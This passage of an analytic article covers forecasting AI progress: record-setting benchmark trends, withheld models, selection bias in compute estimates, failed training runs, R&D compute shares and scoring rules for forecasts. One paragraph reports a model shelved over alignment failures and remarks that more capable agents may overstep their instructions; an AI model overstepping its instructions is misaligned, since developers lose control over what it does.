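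A line through record-setting models describes their scores on the days they set the records. It is slightly too high as a forecast of the best score available on any given day, because that score stays flat until the next record. In the ECI data, the reasoning line is on average 1.1 points above the best available model, which is about four weeks of progress.

A long wait between records widens the gap, and the wait doesn't affect the fit until a new record ends it. Claude Fable 5 set the last record in the data, 162.5, on 9 June 2026. By 27 August the extended line had reached 165.0, and no model in the data had beaten 162.5. This is a form of censoring, since the analyst knew at that point only that the wait would be at least 11 weeks long. By mid-November, newer models had topped the index and ended the wait.

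Chance also affects which models count as record-setters. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points and o3-pro beat o3 by 0.5, but the 90% interval for each Pro model spans more than three points.

#### What happens if companies withhold their best models

Epoch AI publishes its scores, so a reader can test how much a missing record matters. The table shows how the reasoning line would change if companies had not released some models. It keeps the other models' scores fixed, although a full recalculation would shift them slightly.

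| Models in the fit | Points per year | Line on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 record-setters | 14.2 | 170.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 withheld | 14.0 | 169.7 |
| All four record-setters of 2026 withheld | 12.7 | 167.3 |

One missing record hardly changes the forecast. If all four had stayed private, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 would have set the public records instead, and the forecast would be 2.6 points lower, or about two months of progress.

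The slope would also be misleading. When companies start withholding models, the public frontier falls a few months behind the private one. If they kept the same delay from then on, public models would improve at the old speed again, but the fitted line would make the one-off delay look like a lasting slowdown.

There is some evidence that including unreleased models changes estimates of progress. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a METR investigation at the AI company Anthropic. Before the investigation, progress was estimated to be about 1.7 times as fast as in an earlier period. Including recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9 times. The direction fits the table, but the evidence is weak because the account is second-hand, Anthropic redacted parts of the analysis, and the reported interval for the speed-up runs from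 about 1.3 to 3. A fair comparison also needs internal models from the earlier period. Otherwise the estimate counts recent models before release but earlier ones only after release, which by itself would look like acceleration.

### When compute depends on the quality of the algorithms

Even a complete list of models can lead to wrong conclusions about compute, because laboratories don't choose compute at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues that used published models to estimate how fast training methods improve. Ho and colleagues assumed that methods improve steadily with the calendar year and that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill lets the quality of methods differ between laboratories and considers what happens if it affects how much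 a laboratory chooses to train.

To keep the algebra short, he assumes a very large model and a loss floor of zero, which leaves

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × (years passed) − βε

- D is the amount of training data and β its effect on the loss.
- β_year is the effect of one year's improvement in methods. Dividing it by β gives the rate of algorithmic progress.
- ε is how much better than average the laboratory's methods are for that year. The analyst can't see it.

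If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the regression credits the data with part of what the methods achieved. With many models, the estimates settle at

estimated β = β(1 + k)

estimated β_year = β_year − βkg

Here g is the yearly growth in ln D, and k is the covariance between ln D and ε divided by the variance of ln D that remains after removing its time trend. Algorithmic progress looks too slow when k is positive and too fast when k is negative.

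k could plausibly be positive or negative. Whitfill suggests that firms with the largest data sets may also have the best methods, but that a firm already ahead on methods has less need to scale up. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives an example of each. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that a laboratory wants to be sure of its algorithms before it bets on a large run, which would make k positive. Andrew Lohn, a policy researcher, said of the company behind the Grok models that "they kind of tried to brute force their way to a result", and large runs with weaker methods would make k negative.

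Whitfill simulated the error with the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho's study. He set true progress at 45% a year and ran 1,000 simulations for each correlation he tested between data and hidden quality. At a correlation of 0.5, estimated progress was 16.5% a year, and at −0.5 it was 93%.

He cautions that these magnitudes depend on the assumed distribution of hidden quality, especially its variance, and shouldn't be taken too seriously. He is similarly cautious about a rougher comparison. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments and about 0.04 in Ho's study, so if selection were the only cause of the difference, the study would have overstated progress about ninefold. But the two kinds of study differ in many other ways, and Ho's team attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

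The formulas show which forecasts the error affects. In this invented example, β is 0.37, true progress is 45% a year, and data grow by a factor of 2.7 a year, so g is 1.

| | True value | Estimate if k = 0.25 | Estimate if k = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of data, β | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Algorithmic progress per year | 45% | 16% | 93% |
| Yearly fall in ln L if data keep growing as before | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
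| Yearly fall in ln L if data stop growing | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

If data keep growing at the old rate, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right. If growth stops, the same regression predicts less than half the true improvement, or about one and a half times too much.

A run register would help reduce this bias if it recorded the small-scale results that staff had seen when they chose the size of the run. Counting failures wouldn't remove the bias, because no run is missing. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or looking for something that changes a laboratory's compute but not the quality of its methods. A delayed chip delivery might qualify, as long as the supplier didn't favour the most promising customers.

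### Delayed, shelved and disappointing models

A delay, a cancelled release and a poor result each leave a forecast without different information, although news reports often treat them as the same kind of setback.

| Case | What happened | What a public trend lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Held back, then restarted | Nothing permanently; any result comes later |
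| GPT-6.1 Astra | Trained, but release shelved | The model's scores |
| GPT-4.5 | Released, widely seen as disappointing | Nothing, unless the analyst keeps only overall records |
| Grok 4 | Released, not clearly ahead of smaller models | Nothing, unless the analyst keeps only overall records |

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August and then restarted it. An analyst who counted this delay as an abandoned run would overstate the failure rate, and might then count the same run again as a success.

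In early October 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #188* that OpenAI had pulled GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because of alignment failures, meaning it did not behave as its developers intended. OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, instead. The failures don't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra was more or less capable than the models OpenAI released. A more capable agent may find more ways to overstep its instructions, but a training mistake can produce the same behaviour in a weaker one.

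The gap in the public data was also short. By 17 November, Epoch AI had tested the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which topped the ECI together with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Even if GPT-6.1 Astra would have set a record, leaving out that one model should barely change the trend line.

GPT-4.5 matters more for forecasts that start from compute. Transformer reports that, according to Epoch AI, GPT-4.5's successor, GPT-5, used less pretraining compute. On the September ECI figures, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, below the 142.7 that OpenAI's o1 had already reached two months earlier. In Epoch AI's two-line analysis, GPT-4.5 is the last record-setter among models without reasoning, but a single line of overall records would leave it out.

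Grok 4 is also missing from the trend. Transformer describes it as pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but it scored 146.9, just below the 147.5 that o3-pro had reached a month before. An analyst who plotted only models that set an overall record against pretraining compute would therefore leave out two very large runs with modest results, making scaling up look more reliable than it was.

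Neither model shows that larger pretraining runs had stopped helping. Transformer attributes the pause in scaling mainly to a chip shortage and the discovery that reasoning training gave similar gains for far less money.

All four cases became public because a company announced or released something, but outsiders may never hear of a run that a company abandons halfway. A recent disclosure by OpenAI could narrow this gap. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that in November 2026 the company published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time and asked other laboratories to do the same. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.17 is a perplexity of 8.8. It is closer than benchmark scores to what scaling laws predict. Correcting a forecast based on compute would also require laboratories to publish the compute of each run and include the runs that never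 led to a product.

### Does a trend over time already include the failures?

Someone forecasting only how good the best public model will be next year may not need these corrections. If failed runs delayed past models, the release dates already include those delays, so the trend does too.

A simple model shows when this works. Suppose a laboratory makes its attempts one after another and each success builds on the last:

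yearly progress = attempts per year × share that lead to a release × gain per release

With two attempts a year, a success rate of 80% and a gain of 8.75 points per release, progress is 14 points a year, about the rate of the reasoning line. A forecaster can measure this yearly rate without knowing any of the three numbers, and the forecast will be right on average as long as the product of the three stays the same.

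If the success rate falls to 50%, progress drops to 8.75 points a year. Over two years the laboratory gains 17.5 points, compared with the 28 predicted from the old trend. This is close to the worst case, because it assumes the laboratory learns nothing from a failed attempt. If its methods keep improving after a failure, the next success will recover some of the missed gain, and failures will delay progress more than they slow it permanently.

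Competition also protects the public trend from individual failures. If four companies each attempt a new model with a 50% chance of failure, and the failures are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one will succeed. A shared cause of failure, such as a chip shortage, a new law or a widely copied training method that breaks down at large scale, removes this protection.

So the objection holds for short forecasts of the best released model, when nothing suggests that failure, attempt or release rates are changing. Readers can roughly check the number of releases. Epoch AI's table has 43 models from 1 January to 13 August 2025 and 58 from the same period in 2026. Some of the increase may come from better coverage, and many of these models never competed for a record. Even if all of them had, a third more attempts would raise the expected best result by only about a tenth of a standard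 deviation. A change in which models companies withhold is harder for readers to detect, and the refit with four missing record-setters shows that it can matter more.

Trends over time sometimes break for other reasons. A forecaster who extended the trend for non-reasoning models past September 2024 would have missed the increase from 6 to 14 points a year.

A trend over time still can't predict what a run with a given amount of compute will achieve, because it doesn't separate compute from everything else that improved. From February to August 2025, OpenAI went from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 and gained 12.4 ECI points while using less pretraining compute. Dividing the points gained by the growth in pretraining compute would imply that more compute makes models worse, which is absurd. The trend over time can still look sound because, under Whitfill's formulas, the errors cancel as long as compute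 and methods grow together as before. They reappear in a forecast for a different amount of compute.

The public trend also does not show the risk that a particular laboratory faces. In the example with four companies, the trend continues 94% of the time, although each company has an even chance of success. Estimating each company's chance requires a count of launches.

Adding compute estimates to the public data has limited value because the estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI labels its estimates as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on how much the developer disclosed. For one xAI model, Transformer mentions a suggested figure of 10^27 FLOPs and other estimates closer to 10^26. Random errors of this kind flatten a fitted line. If true compute varies across models with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and every estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor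 of 10, the estimated effect of compute will be about 27% too small. This biases the forecast in the opposite direction from leaving out disappointing large runs, and without better data nobody can tell which bias is larger.

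## Making a forecast from the full record

A short-term forecast of the best public model can do without a run register. A forecast for a particular training run or laboratory needs the full record, and a forecaster can build it in six steps:

1. State the target quantity, how to measure it and by what date.
2. Estimate the chance that a run launched at the new scale completes.
3. Predict the result of a run that completes.
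4. Add the time and compute lost to failed attempts.
5. Include the chance of release if the question is about released models.
6. Report the conditional and unconditional forecasts side by side.

A conditional forecast assumes that something happens, usually that the run completes, while an unconditional forecast accounts for the chance that it doesn't. Steps 2 and 3 together make up the two-part model.

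Suppose a laboratory is about to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that it will release a model with a loss of 1.99 or lower within eight months. Each attempt takes four months and has a 60% chance of completing. Failures show only at the end of an attempt, and the laboratory stops after its first completed run. The refitted law predicts a loss of 1.97, and the forecaster assigns that prediction a standard deviation of 0.03. The laboratory releases 80% of models that meet the loss threshold, and it releases them without delay.

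| Forecast | Conditional on completion? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the run | Yes | 1.97 (90% interval 1.92 to 2.02) |
| The run reaches 1.99 or lower | Yes | 75% |
| The next launch reaches 1.99 or lower | No | 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% |
| The laboratory has such a model within eight months | No | 0.84 × 0.75 = 63% |
| The laboratory has released such a model within eight months | No | 0.63 × 0.80 = 50% |

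The 0.84 is the chance that at least one of two attempts completes. If the company tested each model for a month before release, the second attempt would miss the deadline, and the last figure would fall to 36%. The release rate should come from models with similar results, since a company may release strong and weak models at different rates.

### Time and compute lost to failed attempts

Let n be the expected number of failures before the first success. The first attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and the laboratory is then back where it started with one more failure behind it. So n = (1 − p)(1 + n), which gives n = (1 − p)/p and

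expected wait = T + F × (1 − p)/p

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.6, the laboratory should expect 0.67 failures before its first success. The expected wait is then T + 0.67F, where T is the length of a successful run and F is the time until a failure shows. For a four-month run, the wait is 6.7 months if failures show only at the end and 4.7 months if they show after one month. In both cases, the chance of no success in three attempts is 0.4³, or 6.4%.

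| Months since the first launch | Chance of success if failures show at the end | Chance of success if failures show after one month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 84% |
| 6 | 60% | 94% |
| 8 | 84% | 99% |
| 12 | 94% | Over 99.9% |

The table is more useful than the average to anyone with a deadline, because the average doesn't show how likely each finishing date is. In the middle column, the average is 6.7 months, but the laboratory can only finish at 4, 8, 12 months and so on, and it will most likely finish at four.

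The failed attempts also use compute. For each successful run, the laboratory uses on average 1.67 times the compute of one full run, including failed attempts, if failures become apparent at the end of a run, and 1.17 times if they become apparent a quarter of the way through.

Four months is a realistic length. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5's final run at 90 to 165 days. Training times have been growing, though, by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to go beyond about nine months. Longer runs have more time to fail. If failure is equally likely in every week and always means starting again, then

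expected wait = (e^(λT) − 1)/λ

where λ is the monthly failure rate. A 60% completion rate over four months implies a λ of 0.128 and an expected wait of 5.2 months. At the same monthly rate, a nine-month run completes only 32% of the time and the expected wait is 17 months. Resuming from checkpoints shortens this a great deal when the fault is one that a restart can fix.

Pauses add time without adding failures. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a new base model by more than a month to protect it against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 and resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Neither pause reflected a model's results, so a forecaster can add them as a separate delay and leave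 p unchanged.

### Parallel attempts and learning from failure

With enough chips to run two attempts at once, the laboratory has an 84% chance that at least one succeeds in the first four months. If failures become apparent only at the end of a run, the expected wait falls from 6.7 months to 4.8, while the compute per success rises from 1.67 runs to 2.38. Splitting a fixed number of chips between the two attempts instead raises the expected wait to 9.5 months, because each run then takes about eight months.

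The 84% also assumes independent failures. If one shared bug causes them all, the chance stays at 60%.

A team that makes its attempts one after another has time to learn from them. Suppose the chance of success is 60% on the first attempt, 75% on the second and 90% from then on. Compared with a constant 60% chance, the expected wait falls from 6.7 months to 6.0, and the chance of no success in three attempts falls from 6.4% to 1%. If the team needs a month to diagnose each failure, the expected wait rises to 6.6 months. In this example, learning then barely shortens the average wait, but it still makes three failures in a row much less likely.

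### From a research budget to a final run

Outsiders often know roughly what a laboratory spends on compute but not how large its next run will be. To estimate the size of the next run from spending, they need to know what share of the spending goes to final runs.

Denain and Wu (2026) give Epoch AI's latest estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They compared spending on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of the runs that produced released models. The figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are based on documents from their stock-market listings.

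| Company | Period of R&D spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are uncertain. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes work on Hailuo. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, which runs to 24 November 2026, lists no newer estimate of the split.

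The conversion is

spending on one final run = total compute spending × R&D share × final-run share × that run's share of all final runs

Companies spend different shares of their compute on R&D. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal use. That estimate doesn't separate experiments from final runs.

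Take an invented laboratory that spends $20 billion on compute, half of it on R&D. If 10% of the R&D money goes to final runs and the largest run gets half of that, the run costs $500 million. To turn dollars into FLOPs, Denain and Wu use

FLOPs = (dollars / price per GPU-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOPs per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. At $2 per GPU-hour, a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOPs per second and a utilisation of 25%, the run would use about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOPs. Varying the price from $1.50 to $3 and utilisation from 15% to 35% gives a range of 9 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOPs, which doesn't include uncertainty about the shares.

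It would be a mistake to then divide by 1.67 to allow for failed attempts, because the estimates count only the runs that led to released models, and the rest of the R&D budget already includes the failed ones. An adjustment makes sense only if the failure rate is about to change. Suppose 60% of OpenAI's large runs had succeeded and the rest had failed only at the end. Successes would have taken 9.6% of R&D spending and failures another 6.4%, or 16% together. If the success rate then fell to 45% and large runs still took 16% of R&D spending, only 7.2% would go to successful runs.

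The same arithmetic shows why nobody can infer a failure rate from the split. Even if 40% of large runs failed, 84% of the money would have gone to something else, and a failure rate of zero would fit the published figures just as well. According to Denain and Wu, the rest pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas before a final run, and models that the company never releases. Most of these were never candidates for release, and a small run that shows an idea doesn't work is a successful test.

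The shares measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, partly because of failed jobs and idle time between tests. If other R&D work achieved half the utilisation of final runs, the final runs' 9.6% of OpenAI's spending would be about 17% of its R&D FLOPs. The share can also change quickly. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, even though GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

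### Completion rates beyond the largest recorded run

So far we have treated the 60% completion rate as known. In practice, it might be an estimate from three completed runs out of five, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

The forecaster should carry that whole range through the calculation. If every rate was equally likely before the five runs, then afterwards the rate p follows a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 3, and

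chance of no success in three attempts = average of (1 − p)³ = (3 × 4 × 5)/(7 × 8 × 9) = 11.9%

That is almost twice the 6.4% for a rate known to be 60%. If failures show only at the end of a run, the expected wait rises from 6.7 months to 8. Low values of p lengthen the wait more than high values shorten it, so uncertainty about p alone lengthens the average wait.

This accounts only for chance variation among five runs at the old scale. The next run will be larger, and its failure rate may be higher or lower. New instabilities can appear with size, but Epoch AI suggests that laboratories with very large runs may stick to tried recipes, since a failure costs them many times more. A curve fitted to smaller runs cannot show which effect will be stronger. Lourie and colleagues had a similar difficulty with training settings. They tried many models of how the effect of settings changes with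 scale, but none worked consistently, and a model that ignored scale was already a strong baseline.

A forecaster can instead write down a few scenarios and weight them. These weights are invented:

| Scenario at the new scale | Weight | Chance that a run completes |
|---|---|---|
| As at the largest recorded scale | 50% | 60% |
| The decline seen across smaller scales continues | 30% | 40% |
| A new kind of failure appears | 20% | 10% |

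The average completion rate is 44%. Putting 44% into the formula gives an 18% chance of no success in three attempts, but averaging over the scenarios gives 24%. The expected wait is 14 months, and more than half of it comes from the third scenario. The laboratory still has a 65% chance of finishing within eight months. With a spread this wide, the forecaster should report the chance of success by each date as well as the average wait.

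If the first attempt fails, the weight on the third scenario rises from 20% to 32%, and the chance that the second attempt completes falls from 44% to 37.5%. Finding and fixing the cause would raise that chance again. Warning signs from small models, such as the growth in attention logits that Wortsman and colleagues extrapolated, can help a team set the weights before launch.

### Scoring a forecast when the run stops

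Somebody eventually has to score the forecast, and the run may have stopped before the resolution date. The question can become void, stay open or count as a miss. Each rule makes it a different question, so the best honest answer differs too. In the opening example, the forecast is that a model will reach a loss of 1.99 or lower:

| Rule if the run stops | Best honest forecast | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
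| Void | 75% | Ignore the risk of failure |
| Stay open until the eight-month deadline, counting later attempts | 63% | Think about restarts and further attempts |
| Count as a miss | 45% | Allow for every cause of failure |

Forecasters need to know beforehand whether a stopped run will count as a miss or be voided. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Somebody who answers 45% because they expect stopped runs to count as misses scores 0.09 worse on average on each scored question if the organiser voids those runs instead.

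Voiding forecasts on stopped runs is fair to a forecaster who was asked only about completed runs, but it can make a track record misleading. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 launches a 75% chance of reaching its target, and 60 runs complete, of which 45 reach it. With the stopped runs void, the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated, because 45 out of 60 is 75%. But only 45% of all the launches reached the target, so a reader who takes 75% as the chance for a new launch will be too optimistic. An insider who has forecast success also gains if the laboratory stops a run that is going badly, because the losing forecast is dropped from the record.

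Leaving a question open makes sense when a run may restart, as OpenAI's did in October, but the question needs a final date. Without one, a forecast of success can never be proved wrong, and any score published while questions are still open leaves out the slowest projects.

Counting a stopped run as a miss gives the right answer for someone paying for a launch. It also mixes two skills, since a forecaster who knows nothing about scaling laws can score well by predicting cancelled budgets. Under this rule, an insider who forecast failure gains if the run is stopped.

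Splitting the question avoids most of these problems. The organiser asks for the chance that the run completes by the deadline, and separately for the result if it does. The first answer always gets a score, and the second is void if the run doesn't complete. With the logarithmic score, −ln of the probability given to what happened, the two parts add up exactly. For a run that completes and reaches the target,

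−ln(0.60) − ln(0.75) = −ln(0.45)

A forecaster therefore can't gain by ignoring the risk of failure, and readers can see which half of the forecast was wrong.

Questions about dates allow a partial score. Jonkers and colleagues compare a forecast with events only up to the point where observation ended. In the logarithmic version,

score = −ln f(t) if the event happens at time t

score = −ln[1 − F(c)] if observation ends at time c first

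F(c) is the forecast probability that the event happens by time c, f is the corresponding density, and lower scores are better. Suppose a power failure permanently ends a run after three months, before it reaches a certain loss. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of reaching that loss by then scores 0.36, and one who gave 5% scores 0.05. Their predictions for later months don't affect these scores. The method works only for uninformative stops such as this one, not for a run that managers ended because it was progressing too slowly.

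### Checklist for a published forecast

- Name the target quantity, the measurement and the date.
- Give the number of launches behind the forecast, by size and end code.
- Give the completion rate at the largest recorded scale, with the number of runs, and the rates assumed beyond it.
- Give the predicted result of a completed run, with an interval.
- State how long an attempt takes, when failures usually show, and whether attempts run in parallel.
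- If the forecast starts from a budget, state the share that goes to final runs and whether it already allows for failures.
- Give the chance of release if the question is about released models.
- Print the conditional and unconditional forecasts next to each other.
- Fix the rule for scoring a stopped run before launch.
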